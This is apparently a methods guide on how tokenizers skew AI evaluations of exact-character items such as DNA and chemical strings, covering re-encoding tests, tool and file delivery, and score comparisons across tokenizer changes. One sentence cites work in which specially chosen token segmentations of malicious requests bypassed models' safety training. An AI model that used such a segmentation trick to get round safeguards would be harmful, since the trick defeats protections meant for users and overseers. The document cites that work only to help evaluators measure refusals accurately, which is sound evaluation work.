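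This could be a particular problem for DNA, because a model that "corrects" an apparent typo in a sequence may change the answer, whereas it can recover the intended word from an apparent typo in "guarantees".

How much unfamiliar input degrades a model's output also depends on its training. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, Llama and OLMo produced mostly garbled text when given input as single characters. Most of the improvement came during that stage. Two models that share a tokenizer may therefore respond differently to re-encoding because their training differed.

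Score gains from re-encoding can also be misleading. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that splitting text into tokens at random seemed to improve Qwen3 4B's scores on two multiple-choice tests by 27% and 28%. But under the default encoding, the model often failed to follow the instructions, and it scored only 25.9% on one of the tests. Ghosh and Jyothi treat these results as arbitrary. An evaluator should check that a model answers in the right format under the default encoding before interpreting any gain.

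### The multilingual study

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated this kind of experiment in 27 languages on six tasks, including school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. They re-encoded the whole question, including the answer options, and averaged the results for the random version over five sets of cuts. The table shows the average fall as a share of each model's usual score.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
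|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's drops were about twice as large as in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, although the two studies used different tasks. Within the multilingual study, models were more sensitive to re-encoding in languages that their tokenizers already split into many pieces. Even among English science questions, models were more likely to answer incorrectly after re-encoding when the question had more tokens per word.

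Most of the drop in scores remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only alternative segmentations within 5% of the usual number of tokens, so longer input doesn't explain most of it. Larger models were somewhat less sensitive. On a question-answering task, random segmentation lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 14.6% and that of the 14-billion-parameter version by 10.8%.

If accuracy falls because the segmentations are unfamiliar, training on unusual segmentations should reduce the fall. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 8B further on 1,116 English science questions, using 30 copies of each with mostly different segmentations. Its average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random segmentations. The relative fall barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, although they describe the training as an effective remedy. The model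 got better at the questions without becoming less sensitive to random segmentation. Such a small training set can't show whether much more training would help.

These results matter for DNA and chemical strings, which chatbot tokenizers also cut into many short pieces. Unfamiliar cuts could harm performance more on such strings than on English prose, though neither study tested this. Some text is also already split so finely that there is little left to re-encode. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of their main analysis because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters. The same limit applies to numbers in Qwen2.5, which already gives every digit its own token.

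### Spaces and separators

The choice of separator can affect the result. In the letter-counting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, commas and quotation marks raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning on the shortest strings from 45.7% to 96.8%. Spaces raised it only to 58.4%, and commas with spaces to 55.4%.

All three separators keep the letters in different tokens, yet the scores differ by about 40 points. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a space or comma often merges with the letter next to it, while quotation marks leave the letter alone in its token. The quotation marks may also have helped the model keep its place. By contrast, when Singh and Strouse regrouped digits, other separators worked about as well as commas. An evaluator who gets similar results with several separators can be more confident that the token boundaries caused them.

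Adding a single space can change a model's answer. In one example from *TokDrift*, a model had to translate a program containing ".factorial", which its tokenizer split into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the period doesn't affect what the program does, but it put the whole word in one token, and the translation changed from wrong to right.

*TokDrift* tested 24 such changes to spacing and naming on nine models. Averaged over the models, no change raised accuracy by more than 0.32 points or lowered it by more than 2.90. But spacing changes flipped an average of 8.29% of the affected answers between right and wrong. Flips in opposite directions mostly canceled out, so the average accuracy hid much of the effect.

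Unfamiliarity could explain many of these flips. In Java code on GitHub, a pair of parentheses with a space inside is only 0.14% as common as one without, and adding that space was one of the more disruptive changes. Segmentation probably contributed too, because answers flipped more often when the new spacing changed how the tokenizer split a name (11.89% versus 7.24% for Llama 3 70B). However, longer programs contain more names, so the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

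Adding a separator to a chemical string can make the notation invalid. Evaluators should therefore treat inserting spaces into SMILES as a change in notation as well as tokenization.

### Matched models

Training models that differ only in their tokenizers avoids unfamiliar input, because each model is tested with the tokenizer it was trained with. Altıntaş and colleagues trained and released the broadest set of such models, the fourteen TokSuite models. Each has about one billion parameters, and tokens that appear in several vocabularies started training with the same vectors. The tokenizers include those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2.

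Even here, the models had to differ in either the amount of training text or the number of training steps. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text for a tokenizer that uses single bytes and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Giving every model the same text would have given some many more training steps than others. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models that way as a check. The amount of text affected scores on ordinary questions, but didn't explain how much scores fell when the questions were altered.

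They measured that by altering simple questions that most of the models could answer, for example by adding typos or technical notation. Averaged over all kinds of alteration, scores fell by 17% to 27% of their original level, depending on the tokenizer. For science notation and diagrams, the falls ranged from 10% to 43%, but this part of the test had only 44 original questions. The range there was 29% to 36% for the four well-known tokenizers, so the choice among common tokenizers may matter less than the full range suggests.

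An evaluator could run harmless exact-character items on the TokSuite models to see whether the tokenizer alone changes the scores, but the models are probably too weak. They are not instruction-tuned, and Altıntaş and colleagues left harder mathematics and coding tasks out of their benchmark because models of this size performed inconsistently.

Comparisons of matched DNA models have a similar problem with the amount of text. Zhou and colleagues gave every model the same computing budget and inputs of 512 tokens. An input of that length covers about 3,000 letters if the six-letter tokens don't overlap, but only about 500 if each token starts one letter after the previous one, so the models saw very different amounts of DNA per training step. A smaller byte-pair vocabulary also did slightly better than a larger one on all five sets of tasks, so a comparison between two methods can depend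 on the vocabulary size chosen for each.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates the effect of giving a string its own token without training a second model. It compares the last strings that byte-pair encoding adds to the vocabulary with the next ones it would have added. The two groups should be very similar, so a sudden jump in the model's behavior at the cutoff is an estimate of the effect. The estimate applies only to tokens near the cutoff, which may behave differently from common ones.

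An evaluator can't determine from any of these experiments how many points a particular commercial model loses on a particular test. To find out, the evaluator has to re-encode the items for that model.

### An invented comparison of two models

Suppose an evaluator tests models X and Y on exact-character items, then adds separators to the strings and retests both models. The evaluator does the same with prose items as controls.

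| Model and items | Default | Re-encoded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, exact-character | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| X, prose | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Y, exact-character | 55% | 58% | +3 |
| Y, prose | 80% | 79% | −1 |

The small drops on prose estimate how much the unfamiliar format lowers scores. Subtracting them gives a gain of 20 − (−2) = 22 points for X and 3 − (−1) = 4 points for Y, so the new encoding helped X by 18 points more than Y. On the exact-character items, Y led by 15 points with the default encoding, and X led by 2 after re-encoding. If both models had gained 20 points, the default encoding would have made the items harder without favoring either model.

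The calculation assumes that the format would lower a model's accuracy as much on exact-character items as on prose. The multilingual results suggest that this may be wrong for strings that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces. Loose-string items are a useful second control, because they contain the same kinds of strings but don't depend on single characters. The scores also start from different levels, and a fall from 80% to 78% is not necessarily equivalent to one from 40% to 38%. The difference between X and Y has the same sign in log odds as in percentage points. It is about 0.75 in log odds, so re-encoding roughly doubled X's odds of a right answer relative to Y's.

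Because every model answers every item twice, the evaluator can count the answers that changed. With 100 items of each kind, the counts might be:

| Model and items | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, exact-character | 26 | 6 | +20 |
| X, prose | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Y, exact-character | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Y, prose | 3 | 4 | −1 |

If *b* answers improve and *c* get worse out of *n*, the variance of the change is

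(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*²

Adding the four variances gives a standard error of 7.7 points, assuming the two models' changes are independent. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference then runs from about 3 to 33 points. With only 25 items of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −12 to 48 points, which is compatible with no difference.

Even a precise result wouldn't prove that X's tokenizer was the cause, because the separators might have helped X in some other way. If X is an open model, the evaluator can check this by giving it the original text split into different tokens.

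### A procedure for hazardous items

Hazardous test sets are often small and confidential, so it makes sense to do most of the work on harmless items written to match the hazardous ones in string type and length, number of reasoning steps and answer format. For example, a question about restriction sites in an ordinary laboratory plasmid could stand in for a sensitive question about another sequence. Evaluators can easily produce harmless items in large numbers, which narrows the confidence interval, and other researchers can check them.

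The evaluator should choose the items from the audit, before seeing any scores. If items are chosen because model X failed them, its score on them would tend to rise on a second attempt by chance. Running the default encoding twice also helps, since many models vary in their answers to the same question. If 5% of answers change between two identical runs, a similar number of changes after re-encoding is little evidence of a tokenizer effect.

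Next, the evaluator tries several encodings, such as spaces, commas and quotation marks, on the harmless items, plus different tokens for identical text where the model allows it. Reporting only the best result would exaggerate the effect. If five encodings did nothing and their errors were independent, the best would still show a gain of about 1.16 standard errors on average, or about 6 points for X's exact-character items in the example. So the evaluator should choose an encoding using one set of harmless items and measure its effect on another.

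Before running the hazardous items, the evaluator writes down the encoding, the analysis and the thresholds. Under one possible rule, a test is tokenizer-sensitive if the difference between two models is at least 10 points and its confidence interval excludes zero. The effect is negligible if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, and any other result is inconclusive. The invented comparison would then count as sensitive with 100 items of each kind and inconclusive with 25. The right thresholds depend on how large a difference would change a decision about the model.

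The hazardous items then need only two runs per model, one with the default encoding and one with the chosen alternative. The analysis should compare the two answers to each item, as in the table of changed answers. If re-encoding has a large effect on the harmless items and a small or uncertain effect on the hazardous ones, the evaluator should report both results. Using the harmless result to correct the hazardous score would assume that re-encoding affects both sets equally.

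Evaluators should count refusals separately because re-encoding can change how often a model refuses. Ghosh and Jyothi cite a 2025 experiment by Geh and colleagues in which specially chosen segmentations of malicious requests bypassed models' safety training. A model might answer 50 of 100 items correctly and refuse 20 under the default encoding, then answer 58 correctly and refuse 8 after re-encoding. Its score would rise by 8 points, but its accuracy on the items it attempted would barely change, from 62.5% to 63.0%. Evaluators should also compare accuracy on the items the model attempted both times, since the refused items may be harder or easier than the rest.

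## Rerunning items with code execution and domain tools

An evaluator can let a program handle an item's characters instead of re-encoding the item. Code execution lets a model write and run short programs. Domain tools include software for finding restriction sites or designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where a copying reaction starts. A program that reads the sequence directly bypasses the tokenizer, but it also does the counting and calculating, so a higher score with tools doesn't show that the tokenizer was the problem. Models also differ in how well they use tools. All the tests described here used harmless tasks.

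### How a sequence reaches a program

Suppose an item asks how many times the enzyme EcoRI cuts a plasmid of 3,000 bases (DNA letters). Once a short program has the sequence, it can find every GAATTC, the site EcoRI cuts, without error. The table shows the text that the model must write exactly under each delivery method.

| Delivery | Path of the sequence | What the model must write exactly |
|---|---|---|
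| Inline, no tools | Prompt to model | The final number |
| Inline, with tools | Prompt to model to program | All 3,000 bases, then the final number |
| File, with tools | File to program | The file name, then the final number |
| Retrieval, with tools | Database to file to program | The name or identifier of the record, then the final number |

When an item's data is inline in the prompt, the model has to copy it into a tool call before a program can use it, unless the system also stores the prompt where programs can read it. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) distinguishes more generally between pass-by-copy and pass-by-reference. Pass-by-copy puts the data into the prompt as text, so a larger dataset takes more tokens, while in pass-by-reference the model uses a program to retrieve the parts of the original data that it needs.

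If the model downloads a retrieved record to a file, a program can read the sequence from there, but if the search tool returns the sequence as text, the model has to retype it.

Searching with the sequence itself may not help. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a biology retrieval system that removes raw DNA and protein sequences from its search queries because they act as noise in a keyword index. In tests on an earlier version of LABBench2, the system also limited the retrieved text to 1,500 characters, too few for a 3,000-base plasmid.

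Some items require a sequence as the answer, such as a modified plasmid. If a program only displays the sequence, the model has to copy thousands of bases into its reply. The model avoids this if the program writes the sequence to an answer file.

### Copying 3,000 bases

Even a very low error rate makes long copies unreliable. In an invented case, a model copies each base with 99.9% accuracy, and its errors are independent. The chance of a perfect copy is

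0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The table shows how this changes with accuracy and length.

| Accuracy per base | 300 bases | 3,000 bases | 15,000 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 97% | 74% | 22% |

Some models are less accurate than this. Haiku 4.5's errors in copying forty-digit numbers, described earlier, would imply about 98% accuracy per digit if they were independent.

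Real errors are probably not independent. As Wen and colleagues suggest, repeats can make a model continue from the wrong place, and it could then lose many letters at once. One of their tests, which asked models to turn a list of experimental data points into a Python list, closely resembled retyping a sequence into code. If errors came in runs of 30 bases, the same average accuracy of 99.9% would mean one run for every ten copies, and about 90% of copies would be perfect. A highly repetitive plasmid could have a much higher error rate.

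The tokenizer could also affect copying by changing the number of steps it takes. At 2.5 bases per token, the plasmid takes 1,200 tokens. If the error rate were 0.1% per token instead of per base, the chance of a perfect copy would be about 30%. Longer tokens would then help, although there's no evidence that models with different tokenizers make errors at the same rate per token.

As with random substitutions in the one-character test, most of these errors wouldn't change the number of EcoRI sites. A model that copies each base with 99.9% accuracy would copy all 12 bases of two sites correctly about 99% of the time. The errors would be far more likely to cause a wrong answer on an item that asks for the complete sequence of a modified plasmid.

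Delivering the text as a file makes copying it unnecessary, but models sometimes copy it anyway. In one task in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick had to extract seven lines from a file with 100 lines of random text. It succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts. In some of the failures, it read the whole file and picked out the lines itself, or pasted the text into its Python code instead of having the code open the file.

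### LABBench2

*LABBench2* allows a direct comparison of the three delivery methods. Its SeqQA2 set has 20 kinds of question about biological sequences and calculations, with 20 versions of each. CloningQA has 14 tasks that require a complete plan for molecular cloning, which here means building a plasmid from pieces of DNA. Programs check the answers, for example by simulating a reaction with the model's primers. The models' tools were mainly web search and code execution.

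Tools substantially raised scores on both sets and narrowed the gaps between models. Inline delivery generally gave slightly better results than the alternatives. On SeqQA2, file delivery did nearly as well for models that could accept the files. On CloningQA, when they had tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files than with inline delivery. The paper suggests this is because the sequences were often 3,000 bases or longer, which fits the copying calculation.

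GPT-5.2 Pro's file score was misleadingly low because its interface didn't accept the necessary file types, a limitation unrelated to the model's biology skills or tokenizer.

Retrieval scores were very low for every model, even with tools. *LABBench2* includes the inline and file versions partly to show how much of a low score comes from failing to find the right source. Without tools, GPT-5.2 scored 9.5% on the retrieval version of SeqQA2, and 11.5% in a June 2026 rerun of *LABBench2* in the UK government's Inspect Evals collection. A model without tools can't look anything up, so these scores mostly reflect recall or guessing.

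With inline delivery, models did worst on questions that required finding or changing a particular part of a longer sequence, such as primer design, and better on questions about a whole sequence, such as how complex it was. A tokenizer effect could produce this pattern, since a single wrong letter matters more in the first group. But the pattern could also arise because designing a primer requires more biology and more steps than judging a sequence's complexity.

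CloningQA has only 14 tasks, too few for precise comparisons. In the June rerun, GPT-5.2 solved 4 of them using tools and inline delivery. It refused about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds, so it solved roughly half of those it attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that the model's most notable LABBench2 improvement over GPT-5.4 was on CloningQA, where each additional task solved adds about 7 points.

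These results are also from older models. Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances* last updated its LABBench2 leaderboard in March 2026, when GPT-5.2 led the full set of tests with 60.9%. IntuitionLabs has since reported scores of 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 84.2% for Claude Opus 5. Those are overall scores, so they don't show whether retrieval is still a weakness.

### Why tools don't isolate the tokenizer

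To find the share of G and C in a sequence, a model without tools has to identify the letters, count them and divide. A program does all three, so if the model's score rises with tools, the evaluator can't tell which steps the model had been getting wrong.

In LABBench2, tools particularly helped with questions about enzyme kinetics, the speed of reactions that enzymes carry out. These questions depend on calculation and don't normally involve long sequences, so tokenized DNA can't explain much of the gain.

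Software that organizes a model's work can raise scores too. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that makes a plan, searches databases, runs code and retries some failed steps. With four models, it raised average SeqQA2 accuracy by about 36 points according to the report's abstract, or 28 points according to its introduction. Each model kept its own tokenizer. The system may have avoided some character errors, but better planning and calculation could also account for much of the gain.

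File delivery without code execution doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect either. If the service inserts the file's text into the prompt, the tokenizer splits the sequence much as it would with inline delivery. This may be why some models do about equally well with both.

### BenchBench-Cloning

BenchBench-Cloning, published in October 2026, shows what can go wrong when models have both files and suitable tools. Sivakumar and colleagues supplied the starting sequences as files, along with Python, sequence-analysis software and a primer-design program. In 50 of the 65 tasks, the model had to plan how to build a specified plasmid. In the other 15, it also had to decide which pieces of DNA an experiment needed.

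GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6%, and the other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. The table combines all eight systems' results on the 50 planning tasks. For each failed attempt, it shows the first error that stopped the plan.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 544 | 13.6% |
| Unsuitable primers | 2,431 | 60.9% |
| Did not end with a single product | 594 | 14.9% |
| No plan submitted | 186 | 4.7% |
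| A laboratory step failed | 111 | 2.8% |
| The simulator could not read the plan | 104 | 2.6% |
| Wrong sequence | 24 | 0.6% |

Wrong sequences were rarely the first error. But the simulator stopped at the first error, so it could have missed sequence errors in plans that had already failed. A fairer comparison uses only plans that produced a single product. If all 24 wrong-sequence attempts are in that group, about 4% of the single-product plans had the wrong sequence.

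That is much better than we would expect if the systems had retyped the plasmids. The median target had 5,400 bases, and a model with 99.9% accuracy per base would copy that many perfectly less than 1% of the time. The result suggests that using files and programs can prevent most errors in copying long sequences.

Many of the primer failures came from pairing incompatible primers rather than misreading letters. Systems often chose primers that matched the right part of the DNA but stuck to each other or needed very different temperatures. In other plans, systems overlooked chemical marks that stop an enzyme from cutting, or allowed the ends of a cut plasmid to rejoin without the new piece.

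Individual sequence edits were usually correct. One design task required five related pieces of DNA to test how cells read past a stop codon. In 38 of 39 submissions, the systems built the first four correctly, but none included the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 8.6% on BenchBench-Cloning, despite its reported 86.2% on LABBench2. The two tests cover different skills, and a model that can answer many separate biology questions may still fail to produce a workable plan. Since every system had tools, BenchBench-Cloning can't show how much the tools helped or whether they reduced any difference between tokenizers.

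### Do tools remove the bias or replace it?

The argument that tools neutralize tokenizer bias is that when two models tell a program to open the same file, the program receives the same letters. Any remaining difference between the models is more likely to involve biology or planning, which many tests are meant to measure. The narrower gaps on SeqQA2 and the rarity of wrong sequences in BenchBench-Cloning support this argument.

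The opposing argument is that tools replace one unwanted difference with others, because a model now needs to choose the right tool, use it correctly and have a compatible interface. On the *LABBench2* leaderboard, the gap between the best and worst of five models was wider with tools. Average scores across the full set of tests ranged from 32.5% to 40.4% without tools and from 47.1% to 60.9% with them, and GPT-5.2 moved from fourth place to first. The runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting, which may account for part of the change.

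Two versions of the *LABBench2* leaderboard, each with 33 runs, list different leaders on SeqQA2. One lists Claude Opus 4.6, with a mean score of 44.2%, and the other lists Gemini 3 Pro, with 52.5%. The difference probably comes from how they combine results from the three delivery methods.

Models don't always do better with files and tools. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited long documents with or without tools for reading and writing files and running code. The tools didn't help, partly because models tended to rewrite documents instead of using code to make specific changes. The test deliberately excluded tasks that a short program could easily complete, so tools would probably help more with finding a restriction site.

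A model can also get the right result from a program and then fail to use it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that used a water-chemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator's reports could exceed 800,000 characters. The agents either received the report in the conversation, cut to a fixed length, or received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. They computed the correct value about as often either way, but answered with it less often when they had to choose the lines.

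The systems in BenchBench-Cloning differed in software, refusal rate and reasoning setting, as well as in model and tokenizer. Sivakumar and colleagues ran most models in their developers' own software, such as Codex CLI for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. Gemini 4 Argon refused in 104 of its 500 attempts at the planning tasks. It passed 15.2% of all attempts, but 19.2% of those it didn't refuse, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's overall 19.0%. With the same software and tools, Opus 5.5 scored only 7.2% at its lowest reasoning setting.

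Rerunning an item with tools probably removes most of the tokenizer's effect when a program reads the file directly. But the new score measures the model together with its tools, so evaluators shouldn't treat it as a corrected version of the model's score without tools.

### A tools-by-delivery comparison

To find out where a gap between two models comes from, an evaluator can run the same exact-character items with and without tools, delivering the input inline, as a file and through retrieval. Both models should have the same tools, time limit and token limit, and comparable reasoning settings. The evaluator should first confirm that each interface accepts the files by asking for something simple, such as the first line.

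| Where the gap appears | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools, but not with tools and a file | Reading characters or calculating | Separate the two with limited tools |
| With tools and inline delivery, but not with a file | Copying the sequence into a program | Compare the copied sequence with the original |
| With tools and a file, but not inline | File access or tool use | Inspect failed attempts to open the file |
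| With retrieval only | Finding or downloading the record | Check which record the model used |
| In every condition | Biology, planning or general tool skill | Ask about the biology in words and inspect the plan |

If no gap appears in any condition, the test provides no evidence that tokenization favors either model, although opposing effects could cancel each other out. As with re-encoding, equal gains for both models are not evidence that the original items favored one of them.

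Limited tools can help separate reading errors from calculation errors. One tool could return the letters of a stored sequence one at a time, without counting or searching. Another could do arithmetic without access to the sequence. If a model improves with the first tool but not the second, its errors are more likely to come from reading characters than from arithmetic. However, as with separators, the list of letters may also help the model keep its place. Re-encoding the same items is a further check.

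The logs can show where an attempt failed. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* reran all 11,007 of its agents' simulator calls and checked whether the correct value had appeared in something the agent received. For DNA items, an evaluator can check whether the program received the exact sequence, whether it produced the right result, and whether the model reported that result. A wrong sequence in the program's input suggests a copying or retrieval error. If the program had the right sequence but produced the wrong result, the model probably chose the wrong operation or made a programming error.

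The comparison needs far more items than CloningQA's 14 tasks, on which GPT-5.2's score had a standard error of 12.5 points. For two models with similar, independent errors, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores would be about 35 points. With 200 harmless items and scores near 50%, it would be about 10. The evaluator can then run a smaller set of hazardous items under the conditions that best match a real user's tools.

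## Comparing model versions after a tokenizer change

Developers sometimes change the tokenizer between versions of a model, so comparing one developer's versions can raise the same problem as comparing models from two developers. For example, the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, cuts most text into more tokens than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A change like this can create a false trend by altering how exact-character items are split, or by reducing how much text fits within a token limit. No one seems to have published a measurement of either effect on a dangerous-capability test.

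### The Opus 4.7 tokenizer

Anthropic said at the release that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content type. Some outside measurements were higher. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the software developer Willison (2026) found a ratio of 1.46 for Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. The table also includes four documents that he counted for *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). The older counts come from Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, which share a tokenizer.

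| Text | Older tokenizer | Opus 4.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 5,039 | 7,335 | 1.46 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 |
| 4,279 lines of Python code | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 |
| A 30-page PDF, mostly text | 56,482 | 60,934 | 1.08 |
| Universal Declaration, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 |

Data from ordinary use gave similar results. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many developers' models, also counts text in its own unit, equal to four characters for plain English. Summerville reports in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* that the number of Claude tokens per unit rose by 32 to 45% among users who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. This is less exact than Willison's counts because the users didn't send identical text to both models.

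None of these figures covers DNA, SMILES or hexadecimal strings, and the spread from 1.01 to 1.46 makes guessing risky. The evaluator can instead count the tokens in the actual items under both tokenizers, because Anthropic's counting service uses the tokenizer of whichever model the request names. Digit grouping may not have changed, since the two Claude models in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Haiku 4.5 with the older tokenizer and Fable 5.1 with the newer one, gave the same pattern.

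The change reached Anthropic's other models over the following six months, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Each time, the model's use of reasoning changed too.

| Model | Release | Tokens for the same text | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 1.0 to 1.35 times | More at higher effort settings |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | About 1.3 times | Always on |
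| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | About 1.3 times | On by default |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | More, no figure given | On by default |

Sonnet 5's tokenizer, which Anthropic describes as new, is probably the Opus 4.7 tokenizer or very close to it. In Willison's four documents, Sonnet 5 used 5 or 6 fewer tokens than Opus 4.7, whether the document had 3,000 tokens or 56,000. If the two models split text differently, the gap would almost certainly vary with document length, so it more likely comes from a difference in the tokens that the service adds around each message.

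### Changes at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta have also changed tokenizers between versions. OpenAI's vocabulary grew from about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 to about 200,000 for GPT-4o, and Meta's from 32,000 for Llama 2 to 128,256 for Llama 3. A larger vocabulary usually encodes the same text in fewer tokens, so a fixed token limit would tend to hold more text after these changes.

Meta's tokenizer change also affected how numbers are split. Llama 2 gave every digit its own token, while Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left. The misaligned carries that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 can occur with groups of three but not with single digits. If Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 at long addition despite this handicap, the raw scores would understate how much its arithmetic had improved.

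### What a token limit holds

Suppose a test allows 100,000 tokens per run, and the old tokenizer averages four characters per token. A run can then use 400,000 characters. If the same text takes 1.35 times as many tokens under the new tokenizer, the budget holds only about 400,000 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 296,000 characters, or 26% fewer. The new version would need a budget of 135,000 tokens to process the original 400,000 characters.

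This lowers the score only if some runs reach the limit. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, both versions can solve the same 75 given enough room, but 15 of those take between 296,000 and 400,000 characters, which fits within the limit for the old version but not for the new one. The old version scores 75% and the new one 60%, although they are equally skilled. Unlike altered segmentation, the limit can affect prose items as much as exact-character ones.

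Limits can matter a great deal in cyber tests, as the capture-the-flag experiment by Honarvar and colleagues showed. Several other kinds of limit also shrink when the same text takes more tokens:

- **Answer length.** Anthropic warns that an output limit tuned for Sonnet 4.6 may cut off an equivalent answer from Sonnet 5. The limit also covers reasoning, which is off by default in Sonnet 4.6 and on in Sonnet 5.
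- **Input length.** A prompt of 800,000 tokens fits in a window of one million. At a ratio of 1.3, it becomes 1.04 million tokens and no longer fits.
- **Memory.** In some long tests, software summarizes the conversation once it reaches 200,000 tokens. At a ratio of 1.3, this happens after 23% less text, so the model loses exact details sooner.
- **Time.** If a model produces tokens at the same speed as before but needs more of them, it writes less text before a fixed deadline.

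A newer version may also need less text to do the same work. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 in an internal coding test, even with the new tokenizer. Summerville, measuring in OpenRouter's own units, found that the typical reply became 62% shorter for short prompts but 13 to 30% longer for long ones. An evaluator therefore can't use the ratio between the tokenizers to predict how much a score will change, and has to check how many runs ended at the limit.

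### Why the old score can't just be subtracted

The difference between two versions' scores combines several changes:

change in score = training + segmentation + limits + test conditions

The difference between the old and new models' scores can't separate the effect of the tokenizer change from the effects of other changes to the model. An evaluator can't isolate the tokenizer's effect by running the old model with the new tokenizer, because a model learns vectors only for the tokens in its own vocabulary.

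Training could even have lowered Opus 4.7's cyber scores, since Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities in particular. Anthropic also released it with safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests. The model follows instructions more literally, so prompts written for earlier versions sometimes give unexpected results. Any of these could lower a cyber score regardless of the tokenizer.

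Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 lists scores from before and after the tokenizer change side by side. The notes to its summary table don't mention the tokenizer, but they explain why two of Opus 4.7's scores differ from those published earlier. In one case, Anthropic had fixed a bug and raised the limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

One test in the system card, GraphWalks, consists largely of exact strings. It fills the prompt with a network whose points are labeled with hexadecimal hashes. The model must list either the points a given number of steps from a starting point or the "parents" that link directly to it. Scores are out of 100 and fall when the model omits correct points or lists incorrect ones.

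| GraphWalks task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points at a distance, 256K prompts | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| Parents, 256K prompts | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Points at a distance, 1M prompts | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| Parents, 1M prompts | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, which introduced a new tokenizer, three scores rose by 8 to 24 points and one fell by 1.8. From Opus 4.7 to 4.8, for which Anthropic's release notes list no tokenizer change, all four scores rose, two of them by about 27 points. Training can evidently produce gains this large without a new tokenizer, so the earlier gains don't show that the new tokenizer made hashes easier to read. It could still have raised or lowered the scores between 4.6 and 4.7.

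Test conditions can change even when the tokenizer doesn't. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort setting, and its default is medium instead of high. Two versions run at the same named setting may therefore use very different numbers of tokens.

### A bridging procedure

The evaluator connects the old series of scores to the new one by running both model versions on the same day with the same items, tools and graders. Archived scores are a poor substitute for rerunning the older version. When Anthropic changed its setup for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, it reran the older models too.

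The old version may not be available for long. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 with two months' notice, though researchers could apply for continued access. If the old version is gone, the evaluator should start a new series of scores and mark the break, because later runs can't show how much of the jump came from the tokenizer.

Both versions should use default sampling settings, since Opus 4.7 rejects requests that change the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The evaluator should also set the effort level explicitly and check how the scoring script handles refusals. Claude's service returns a refusal as a successful response with a special label, so a script that ignores the label could score the refusal as a wrong answer.

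The evaluator then scores exact-character and prose items separately. Prose items that DIF tests have shown to behave alike across versions can serve as anchor items. The change in score on these items estimates how much the new version improved in general. Any further change on the exact-character items could come from segmentation or from training that improved the model's handling of sequences or code.

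Next, to equalize the budgets by characters, the evaluator counts the tokens in the text of a few trial runs under both tokenizers and multiplies the new version's limit by the ratio of the new count to the old. The trial runs should come from the test itself, because the ratio differs between Python and English. Anthropic returns only a summary and a token count for the raw reasoning of models such as Fable 5, so the evaluator has to assume that the hidden reasoning has the same ratio as the visible text.

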